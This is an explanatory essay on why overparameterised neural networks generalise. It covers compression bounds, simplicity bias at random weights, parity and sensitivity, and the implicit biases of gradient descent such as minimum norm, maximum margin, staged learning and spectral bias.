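Here R(h) is the expected error of a function h on new inputs, R̂(h) is its error on n training examples, and P(h) is the weight assigned to h before anyone saw the data. If functions with shorter descriptions get more weight, a function that takes C bits to describe has a weight of roughly 2^−C. The number of functions the network can represent doesn't appear in the formula.

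With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a network that fits the images perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits has an expected error of at most about 26%. If the network has instead memorised random labels from ten categories, the labels alone take about 166,000 bits, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind for a real network with millions of parameters, which put its CIFAR-10 error below 16.6% with at least 95% confidence.

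Wilson also argues that the preference gets stronger as networks get larger. He cites evidence that larger networks can take up less memory than smaller ones when compressed after training. This goes further than Hubinger, who suspected that noise in the weights would make the full description of a larger network longer. Wilson also cites a measure called effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights noticeably raises the loss. In one image network, it rose with size up to the interpolation threshold and then fell.

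Wilson concedes that we still don't know why this happens, and that measures of flatness depend on how one writes down the weights. The evidence that large networks keep a soft preference is strong, since AlexNet's lead over the fully connected networks is hard to explain otherwise. The claim that size strengthens this preference is plausible but less certain, especially when a network does not fit its data exactly.

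### Are language models overparameterised?

Shah expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised, because there is so much data to train them on. Wilson also says that language models often aren't overparameterised. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters and, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 15.5 tokens per parameter. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so it trained on 484 tokens per active parameter.

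The ratio of training tokens to parameters varies a great deal. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. Other developers' reports from 2026 describe corpora of 8.2 trillion tokens (*A.X K2 Technical Report*) and 12.5 trillion (*Motif 3*), and a target of about 20 trillion for the first phase of training alone (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*). A model the size of Kimi K3 would have about three to seven tokens per parameter if it were trained on any of these amounts.

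However, counting parameters is a crude test. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take a billion parameters, one for each pairing of an example with a category. The Inception network that learned 95% of its random labels has fewer than 30 million. Learning a label only requires picking the right category, which is easier than matching a thousand output numbers exactly.

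Morris and colleagues offer a better unit, bits memorised per parameter. They trained small Transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the numerical precision of the weights barely raised this. The figure isn't universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different family of very small Transformers.

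At 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 could store 3.6 trillion bits. The three-billion-parameter models in the Nexus experiment had a loss of about 1.6 nats (2.3 bits) per token. If Kimi K2 had the same loss, memorising the information it couldn't predict in its 15.5 trillion training tokens would take about 36 trillion bits, ten times its capacity. Its real loss may well be lower, but it would have to be about a tenth as high for that information to fit. By this estimate, Kimi K2 is clearly underparameterised for its pretraining data as a whole.

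Language models can still show double descent when their data are scarce. Morris and colleagues found it on real text when the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) found it in text models trained for many passes over the same data. Large models typically train on most of their text about once, although developers often repeat the parts they value most. Repetition may be riskier for mixture-of-experts models like Kimi K2, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that such models overfit more to repeated data.

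In one-pass training, inductive bias affects which patterns the network learns first and how quickly. It does not select among many exact fits, because the network never reaches a stage where those are available. Each batch of text is new, so the loss on it, measured before the weights change, is effectively a test loss. Two architectures may both be able to represent a rule, but if one needs ten times as much text to learn it, only the other may have learned it when training stops. Hubinger made a similar point about short training runs, in which the data have done less to override the initial bias.

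This is mostly an inference from how the training works. Morris and colleagues come close to testing it. They found that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to learn general patterns. But they compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, so the result doesn't show the order of learning within a single pass.

A model that is underparameterised overall can still be poorly constrained on rare topics. Trillions of tokens determine how it continues common phrases, but a handful of sentences about farriers are consistent with many possible rules. Fine-tuning on a small dataset also raises the ratio of parameters to data. If engineers fine-tuned Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens, it would have 10,000 parameters per token, and several passes could bring it to one of many nearly exact fits to the data.

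## Do networks with random weights already favour simple functions?

AlexNet's lead over the fully connected networks shows that an architecture can favour some functions over others, but not which ones it favours. The most direct way to find out is to skip training. Researchers fill a network with random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this millions of times.

Each setting of the weights gives the network one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Some functions may therefore have far more settings than others. The probability P(f) that random weights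 produce a function f measures only model bias, because it does not depend on data or an optimiser.

### Counting functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues used yes-or-no functions like the oatmeal rules, but with seven inputs instead of three. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and about 2,000 parameters. Its neurons used the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The team checked that this network can represent almost all of the functions, so restriction bias has little effect here.

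The researchers drew up to ten billion sets of weights. Some functions came up repeatedly, although the chance of any repeat would have been less than one in a billion billion if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), which is 1.1% for the most common function and 0.11% for the tenth. The sample covers only the most common functions, but if the pattern holds for the rest, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

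The common functions were also simple. A preference for functions that are simple by some stated measure is called simplicity bias, and here the measure was description length. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived an upper limit that applies to many kinds of map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated description length of f in bits, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, ten extra bits of description lower the limit about a thousandfold.

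A coding argument explains why random weights rarely produce functions that have no short description. Suppose two people know a network's architecture, and one wants to tell the other which function some random weights produced. They can agree on short code words for common functions, as Morse code uses a single dot for E. A function that turns up once in a thousand draws of the weights then needs about ten bits. So every common function has a short description, as long as the architecture itself doesn't take many bits to describe.

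The argument sets only an upper limit on how probable a function can be, so a simple function can be rare too. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that a given map is biased, only that any bias will stay within this limit. The evidence that neural networks are biased comes from the sampling.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of every function, so researchers estimate it. They list the function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and compress the resulting string with the Lempel–Ziv method, which is related to the one used in zip files. The method splits the string into "words", starting a new word whenever the current stretch stops matching anything earlier. The estimate is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times seven bits (log₂ 128).

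This estimate depends on the order of the list. The rule "copy the first input" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if the inputs are in counting order, which compresses very well, but it gives a string that looks random if they are shuffled. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order isn't part of the function, but they found that probability also fell as complexity rose on other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula. A convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs showed a similar pattern, with complexity measured by the density of the boundaries between categories.

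### The chaotic regime

Simple functions are common in random networks, but this doesn't show that a preference for them helps trained networks to generalise. A better test is to weaken the preference and check whether test error rises. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using ten-layer networks with the tanh function, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its width, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

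When σ_w is small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When it is large, small differences grow from layer to layer until nearly identical inputs give unrelated outputs. Simplicity bias is weaker in this regime, which physicists call chaotic. ReLU networks wouldn't have worked for this experiment, because their simplicity bias barely changes with σ_w.

The team trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 had a much higher test error than the one with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. The σ_w = 8 network usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 network usually learned simpler ones.

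This is surprising because the σ_w = 8 network still strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of description length, K. Suppose each function's probability falls as 2^(−aK). If a is 1, the probability halves with every extra bit, which cancels the doubling, so random weights are about as likely to give a function of 30 bits as one of 100. If a is 0.9, the probability falls slightly more slowly, and functions of 120 bits are, taken together, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as functions of 20 bits. Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), puts a at 1 in the ordered regime and below 1 in the chaotic regime.

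A further experiment compared this preference with a hard limit. The team trained on 100 inputs and threw away every solution whose complexity exceeded a cut-off. When a learner chose at random among the remaining functions, its test error rose steadily as the cut-off moved above the target's complexity. The cut-off hardly mattered for the σ_w = 1 network, which never produced a function above about 70 bits in 10,000 runs. The σ_w = 8 network never produced one below that level. The σ_w = 1 network's soft preference for simple functions therefore had the same effect as a restriction, as Wilson argues such a preference can.

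Larger σ_w and extra layers also raised test error when the team trained tanh networks on small sets of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. But changing σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts, which might explain the higher error. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this by taking an architecture that favours simple functions and starting gradient descent from weights that gave a complex one. The trained network didn't end up with a complex function. This suggests that the architecture matters more than the starting point, at least in small networks, but it doesn't establish how far the preference at random weights explains trained networks in general.

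### Which components produce the preference?

Teney and colleagues also looked for the source of the preference. They took networks with two inputs and random weights, computed each network's output at every point on a grid, and displayed the outputs as a greyscale image. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient, and a very complex one looks like television static. They measured complexity in three ways: the average frequency of the waves that make up the image, with stronger waves given more weight; a similar calculation using polynomials instead of waves; and Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

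| Component | What it is | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar functions | the fixed function in each neuron | lowers it |
| Layer normalisation | rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread | lowers it |
| Residual connections | add a layer's input to its output | lower it |
| Width | neurons per layer | none |
| Larger weights | | raise it, but not with ReLU |
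| Depth | number of layers | raises it, but not with ReLU |
| Multiplicative interactions | multiply internal signals together, as attention does in Transformers | raise it |

Simplicity bias depends on a network's design. With tanh or sine activations in place of ReLU, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. The team also built a network without a bias towards any frequency. Its random functions looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it had no practical use.

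Making random networks wider did not change their bias towards simple functions. If Wilson is right that this bias grows with network size, the growth probably comes from training.

A strong preference for simplicity can also hurt generalisation. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by M. The label alternates faster as M gets smaller. ReLU networks generalised for M = 10 but not for M = 7 or 4, even though they fit the training data perfectly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions when a tuned multiplier raised their preferred complexity. Others failed with every multiplier tried, so the right level of complexity isn't enough by itself.

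In another task, either a handwritten digit or a band of colour beside it was enough to predict the label. Networks with the strongest preference for simplicity relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate preference were best at using the digit.

Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLU, layer normalisation and residual connections became popular because engineers kept whatever worked on real data, which tend to have simple patterns. That would explain why a preference for simple functions suits so many problems, but it wouldn't make the preference universal.

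### Parity and the meaning of "simple"

For functions of yes-or-no inputs, researchers often measure simplicity by sensitivity. This is the average number of inputs that would change the output if someone flipped them one at a time:

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with input i flipped))

The table compares three functions of seven inputs. Majority is 1 if at least four inputs are 1, and parity is 1 if an odd number of them are. The last column gives the number of clauses in the shortest formula of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)".

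| Function | Sensitivity | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 2.19 | 35 |
| Parity | 7 | 64 |

Parity takes one short sentence to define and one line of code to compute, but it is complex as a logical formula made of clauses. Flipping any input changes the answer, and no function of seven inputs needs more clauses. Mingard's thesis includes a simplified network whose weight settings correspond one-to-one to such formulas. In this network, random weights strongly favoured functions with short formulas. Training failed on parity, and more examples made generalisation worse.

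This gives a partial answer to John Maxwell's objection that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. Where the two differ, as they do for parity, the networks seem to favour something closer to smoothness. The formula for P(f) still holds, because it allows functions with short descriptions to be rare. But networks do not favour every function that a programmer could write in a few lines.

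Transformers show a similar pattern. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which they tended to learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) cites work showing that Transformers struggle to learn parity even though some settings of their weights compute it. Attention may be part of the reason. It takes weighted averages over the tokens, so changing one token among many tends to have a small effect. However, these results are about trained networks, so they don't separate the architecture's bias from the optimiser's.

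### Learning from noisy inputs

Errors in the inputs are less likely to change the output of a network with low sensitivity. If each input flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p × I[f]. When 2% of inputs flip, the output changes at most 4.4% of the time for majority and 14% for parity.

Peters and colleagues flipped random bits in the training inputs, kept the original labels and tested the networks on clean inputs. When the label was the majority value of a few of the input bits, the median Transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest noise levels. When the label was the parity of 4 of the 20 input bits, Transformers and LSTMs were about equally successful without noise, but only Transformers learned the rule with noise.

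Transformers typically failed on random functions of a few inputs, although their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. To see how both can be true, suppose the label is 1 only if three inputs are all 1, and each input flips a quarter of the time. If all three noisy inputs are 1, the chance that they are all correct is 0.75³, or 42%. It is therefore best to always predict 0, which is wrong for one clean input in eight. Parity and majority with an odd number of inputs are unusual because the best rule for noisy inputs is also the best rule for clean ones.

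Peters and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the Transformers' simplicity bias and partly to the fact that the best rule for noisy data tends to be less sensitive than the true rule. In the example, the second cause is enough to explain the failure, because a learner with no preference for simplicity would also choose "always 0" if it minimised its error on the noisy data. LSTMs, which have less simplicity bias, also failed.

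The preference for low sensitivity should matter most when a wrong rule and the right one do about equally well on the noisy data. The team built such a case, and the Transformers settled on the wrong rule. They escaped it when the loss included a penalty for high sensitivity, which is puzzling if too strong a preference for low sensitivity caused the failure.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared Transformers with plain multilayer networks on a harder form of parity, in which a hidden half of the inputs determines the label. With 20 inputs, there are 184,756 possible halves. Transformers coped better with wrong labels but struggled when the parity involved many inputs, even with plenty of data. The plain networks handled such parities better and improved steadily as the data grew.

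With a fixed number of training steps, giving the Transformers more distinct examples sometimes lowered their accuracy. Their accuracy on the training data was also low, so they were learning too slowly rather than fitting the data with a bad rule. The comparison doesn't isolate model bias, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and a lower learning rate, and only they used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Paren argues that no single way of matching the two would be clearly fair.

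### From seven inputs to language models

Most of this evidence comes from tiny problems. In the *Peer Review File* for the paper by Mingard and colleagues, an anonymous referee called the paper's setting "extremely unrealistic" and said the title should mention only networks of that size with seven inputs. The team replied that the network can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, which is the puzzle they wanted to explain. They also got very similar results from calculations for infinitely wide networks.

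The reply addresses the size of the network better than the size of the problem. Researchers can count how often random weights produce a given function when it has only seven inputs. A language model's input may be thousands of tokens long, with tens of thousands of options for each token, so no feasible sample of random weights would produce the same function twice.

Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of text written by an untrained language model. They gave random weights to GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and had it continue from a single random token for 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. Averaged over 1,000 sequences, the output was relatively easy to compress, which they took as a sign of simplicity. Replacing the model's usual neuron function with ReLU made the output simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made it more complex, much as in the small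 networks. But a model that repeats one token forever would count as extremely simple by this measure, so the test is weak evidence of which rules a Transformer would favour when learning a language.

Haris and colleagues gave trained versions of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa sequences of 256 tokens and measured each token's influence, meaning how much the output changes when that token changes slightly. In each model, five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens had the most influence. They argue that average sensitivity doesn't capture this concentration well, and propose measuring how stable the output is when noise affects all the tokens at once. Because these models had already been trained on text, some of the concentration may come from the data.

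Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds during training. They don't claim that the preference for simple functions at random weights explains modern language models.

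## Which solution does gradient descent choose among those that fit equally well?

Random weights show what an architecture favours before training. Training has preferences of its own, and a model with two weights is enough to show them. The model multiplies two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5, so it fits perfectly whenever

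w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). Their predictions differ on other inputs. For the input (1, 0), these four pairs predict 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### The nearest solution

Let r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the error and r² the loss. The slope of the loss is 2r with respect to w₁ and 4r with respect to w₂, so every step of gradient descent changes w₂ twice as much as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ stays twice as large as w₁, and the only solution with that property is (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the distance to (1, 2) each time.

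The solution (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), which is its distance from (0, 0). The solutions form a straight line, and gradient descent approaches that line at a right angle, which is the shortest route. If it started at (4, 0), it would stop at (4.2, 0.4), the solution nearest to that starting point. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) explains that the same holds for linear models with any number of weights. Belkin and colleagues' account of double descent relies on this preference for small weights, which does not come from the loss.

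### The same functions, written differently

Suppose we now write each weight as a difference of squares, w₁ = a₁² − b₁² and w₂ = a₂² − b₂². Any real number is a difference of two squares, so the model can represent the same functions as before. We initialize all four new parameters to the same small positive number α and train with very small steps.

The slope of the loss is now 4ra₁ for a₁ and 8ra₂ for a₂. Because each slope is proportional to the parameter itself, a₁ and a₂ grow like savings with compound interest, and a₂ grows at twice the rate. By the time a₂ is 100 times its starting size, a₁ is only 10 times its own. Meanwhile b₁ and b₂ shrink. Solving the equations gives these final weights:

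| Starting size α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

As α approaches zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5). This solution is sparse, meaning it uses few of the inputs, and it has the smallest sum of absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|. As α gets very large, the result approaches (1, 2). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved this for any number of inputs. They also found the exact quantity that training minimises, which shifts gradually from the sum of absolute values to the sum of squares as α grows.

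Both versions of the model use the same data, loss and training rule, and can represent the same functions. Algorithm bias therefore depends on the model's parameterization as well as on gradient descent. An engineer who rearranges a network's parameters may change which solution training finds, even if the network can represent no new functions.

The starting weights affect both the untrained network's outputs and the path of training. In this example, the untrained model outputs zero for every input, whatever the value of α, so the difference between the solutions comes entirely from the path.

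Whether small or large starting weights are better depends on the problem. Suppose only k of d inputs affect the answer. Woodworth and colleagues show that training from tiny weights then requires a number of examples roughly proportional to k × log d, while training from large weights requires a number proportional to d. They call the large-weight case the kernel regime, because the network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed at the start. Tiny weights lead to the "rich" regime, in which training changes the features. Getting very close to the sparse solution can require an exponentially small starting scale α, so real networks may well lie between the two regimes.

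### Maximum margin

Classification is different because cross-entropy never reaches zero. If a linear model with two classes gives an example a score of m in favour of the correct class, the loss on that example is log(1 + e^−m). Once the model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every m and lowers the loss without changing any decisions. Training therefore enlarges the weights without limit, and the model's decisions depend only on their direction.

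Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution. Its boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The reason is that an example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as e^−m. An example with m = 10 has about 22,000 times the pull of an equally large one with m = 20, so the examples nearest the boundary end up determining where it goes. After t steps, the weights are

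w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t. If a model takes a thousand steps to get within some distance of that direction, it needs about a million to halve the distance and a trillion to halve it again.

In this limit, neither the starting weights nor the step size matters, as long as the steps are small enough for training to converge. Real training stops well before this limit, and Vardi points out that the starting weights can then matter a great deal. In some simple networks, they still determine which kind of solution training finds even when the loss is as low as 10⁻¹⁰. The loss function and the optimiser also matter. Losses that shrink more slowly than exponentially can lead to a different solution,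 and Adam reached a different boundary in one of Soudry and colleagues' tests.

The team also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The theorem covers only linear models, so it does not apply to this network.

| Epochs | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
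| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The weights kept growing slowly, as the theory predicts. The loss on held-out images more than doubled even though the network made fewer mistakes, because larger weights raise the probability it assigns to its remaining wrong answers. An engineer who watched only the validation loss would have stopped too early. But almost all of the improvement in accuracy came before the network had fitted every training image, and the last 2,000 epochs added only 0.02 percentage points.

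As in regression, the arrangement of the weights affects which solution training reaches. According to Vardi, fully connected linear networks reach the same maximum-margin boundary at any depth. If each neuron connects to only one neuron in the next layer, training favours sparse solutions instead. In linear convolutional networks, it favours solutions made of few frequencies.

### Strong patterns first

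The results so far describe the solution that training would eventually reach if it continued. By the estimate for Kimi K2, large language models stop training long before they fit their data exactly, so the order in which they learn things may matter more.

The simplest model with an interesting order is a linear network with two layers. It can represent nothing that a one-layer linear network can't. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the relation between its inputs and outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s, called its singular value. If u is the strength the network has learned so far, then

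τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is larger for smaller step sizes. The factor u appears because the signal passes through both layers, and each layer's slope is proportional to the other layer's weights. While the weights are tiny, almost nothing happens. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. The time this takes is about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε), where ε is the small starting value, so it is roughly proportional to 1/s.

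Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at u = 0.001. By time 2τ, the two-layer network has learned more than 99.9% of the strong pattern and about 5% of the weak one. A one-layer network would have learned 86% of each. The staged learning therefore comes from the second layer, even though that layer doesn't expand the set of functions the network can represent.

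If training runs to the end, the two-layer network learns both patterns, and the order in which it learns them does not affect the final solution. If training stops between the two stages, the network has learned a rule of lower rank, which is built from fewer patterns.

Saxe and colleagues' formula assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and specially aligned starting weights, but it also closely matched simulations that started from small random weights. A network with tanh neurons followed similar curves on the same task, although the researchers warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

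In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended the idea to other designs. They proved that the best solution of a narrow network generally reappears in a wider one as a saddle, a point where every slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Training can therefore linger near a solution that needs one unit, then move to one that needs two. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected network, a filter in a convolutional one and an attention head in a simplified Transformer layer.

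Their theory predicts that these stages have different causes in different architectures, and their simulations agreed. In linear networks, the stages come from differences in pattern strength, so they disappeared when all the strengths were equal. In simplified attention, they come from chance differences among the heads' starting weights. Equal strengths or more heads shortened those stages but didn't remove them. Large random starting weights mostly remove the stages in both architectures. Changing the optimiser can also remove them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once.

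### Slow waves before fast ones

Any reasonably well-behaved curve is a sum of waves. The low-frequency waves give its broad shape and the high-frequency ones its fine detail. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, and tracked how much of each wave it had learned. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, a tendency called spectral bias.

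Even when the team made the fastest wave ten times as tall as the slowest, the network learned the slow waves first, so the order doesn't seem to depend on the fast waves being weaker. The team suggests that fast waves require larger weights, which take time to grow. When they nudged a trained network's weights at random, the fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones. This suggests that weights encoding fast waves fill less of weight space, which bears on the volume hypothesis.

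The same bias can protect a network from noise in the labels. When Rahaman and colleagues added a high-frequency wave to the labels of handwritten digits, the network learned the digits first and the wave later, so stopping training early gave good predictions. A low-frequency wave did more harm because the network learned it right away. The difficulty of learning parity, an extreme case of a high-frequency function, fits this pattern.

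Theory supports these experiments in a narrower setting. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that very wide, shallow networks learn low frequencies much faster than high ones when the data are spread evenly. It also shows that two-layer networks without the constant b in each neuron can't represent some simple low-frequency functions, so there the model's restriction overrides the algorithm's bias toward low frequencies.

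The activation function also affects the strength of the bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) argues that ReLU weakens it, because each neuron can put a sharp kink in the output. Teney and colleagues found that random networks stay simple with ReLU but may not with tanh. These claims don't quite conflict, since the first is about the speed of learning and the second is about networks before training, but they make it hard to call any activation function "simpler" without saying whether that means before or during training.

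*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports that modern image classifiers also show spectral bias. However, changes to training that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier's output changes little among pictures of cats but may have to change sharply between cats and dogs.

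### Simple statistics first, and a caution about data

Networks also tend to learn simple statistics before complex ones. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which networks first separated classes by their average inputs, then by how pairs of input features vary together, and only later by more complicated relations.

The simplest statistic a language model can learn is how common each token is, followed by how common pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) are, and then triples. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which language models' predictions matched these statistics in that order during training, across sizes and architectures. After "the nurse said that", a model at the bigram stage bases its prediction only on "that", so it would give "she" the same probability if the sentence were about a blacksmith. A stereotype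 about nurses can affect its predictions only after it has learned to use longer contexts.

The total loss of a language model usually falls smoothly, but this is compatible with learning in stages. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens and found that each token's loss tends to fall in a burst, with a similar shape across tokens. The bursts come at different times, so the total loss falls smoothly.

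Biderman and colleagues suggest that training may favour whatever patterns are unusually common in the data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, may make simple patterns common. If so, gradient descent's apparent preference for simple rules would come largely from the data.

In text, simplicity and frequency are hard to separate as explanations, because a shorter sequence is always at least as common as any longer sequence that contains it. For example, every occurrence of "said that she" includes an occurrence of "that she".

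Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with waves is better evidence for a real preference for simple patterns, because the network learned slow waves first even when the fast ones were taller. Two-layer linear networks give more support to the caution that the apparent preference may come from the data. The algorithm makes these networks learn the strongest pattern first, but the data determine which pattern that is, so they would learn a complicated pattern first if it were the strongest. Both explanations are probably partly right, but how much each contributes in language models is unknown. Training on artificial text in which complicated patterns have the strongest statistical signal would be a fairer test than more observations of ordinary text.

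### Step size, noise and flatness

Most of the theorems above assume extremely small steps. With larger ones, gradient descent deviates from the path of steepest descent in a systematic way. Barrett and Dherin (2020) showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that, to a good approximation, it follows the path of steepest descent for a modified loss:

L + (η/4) × ‖∇L‖²

Here η is the step size and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. For the loss w²/2, one step of size 0.1 takes w from 1 to 0.9. Following the slope continuously for the same time would take w to 0.9048 on the original loss and to 0.9003 on the modified loss, which is much closer to the actual step's 0.9.

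The added term mildly penalizes steep regions, and a larger step size strengthens the penalty. Every slope is zero at an exact fit, so the penalty doesn't rank the solutions that fit exactly, but it does change the path the weights take during training. In the plain two-weight model, the path doesn't change either, because every step still moves the weights in the direction (1, 2).

Training on small random batches adds noise. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that the average path of SGD involves a similar penalty, computed from the slopes of the separate batches. Suppose the slope is 3 on one batch and −1 on another. The overall slope is 1, as is its square, but the average of the two squared slopes is 5. The extra 4 measures how much the batches disagree. Noise therefore pushes training towards weights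 on which the batches agree, which is close to what Nexus is designed to do.

Noise can also reduce the influence of the starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that noisy steps of finite size can erase traces of those weights that nearly continuous training would preserve.

Penalising steep slopes should lead training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers have proposed that trained networks generalise because they reach such minima. The idea has some appeal because weights in a flat region can be specified less precisely, and so in fewer bits, which links flatness to simplicity.

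The two-weight example shows a difficulty. The table reports sharpness, the opposite of flatness, as the sum of the loss's curvature in each parameter. In the last column, b₁ and b₂ are zero.

| Solution | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values | Sharpness, plain weights | Sharpness, squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 10 | 72 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 80 |

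With plain weights, all the solutions are equally flat. With squared weights, the flattest is (5, 0), which has neither the smallest norm nor the smallest sum. Both columns contain the same functions, so flatness depends on how the model is written as well as on what it computes.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) makes this objection for ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For a neuron that has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and must output 1 for the input 1, this rescaling raises the sharpness from 4 to about 200. The two versions generalise equally well because they are the same function, so flatness measured this way cannot be what makes a function generalise.

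The objection is sound, but it gives little information about which minima training reaches. In Saxe and colleagues' two-layer networks, very small steps preserve the difference between the squared weights of the two layers, and the same holds for a ReLU neuron. Training that starts with balanced weights therefore won't produce the lopsided version. Within one architecture and training recipe, flatness could still be a useful sign of a good solution.

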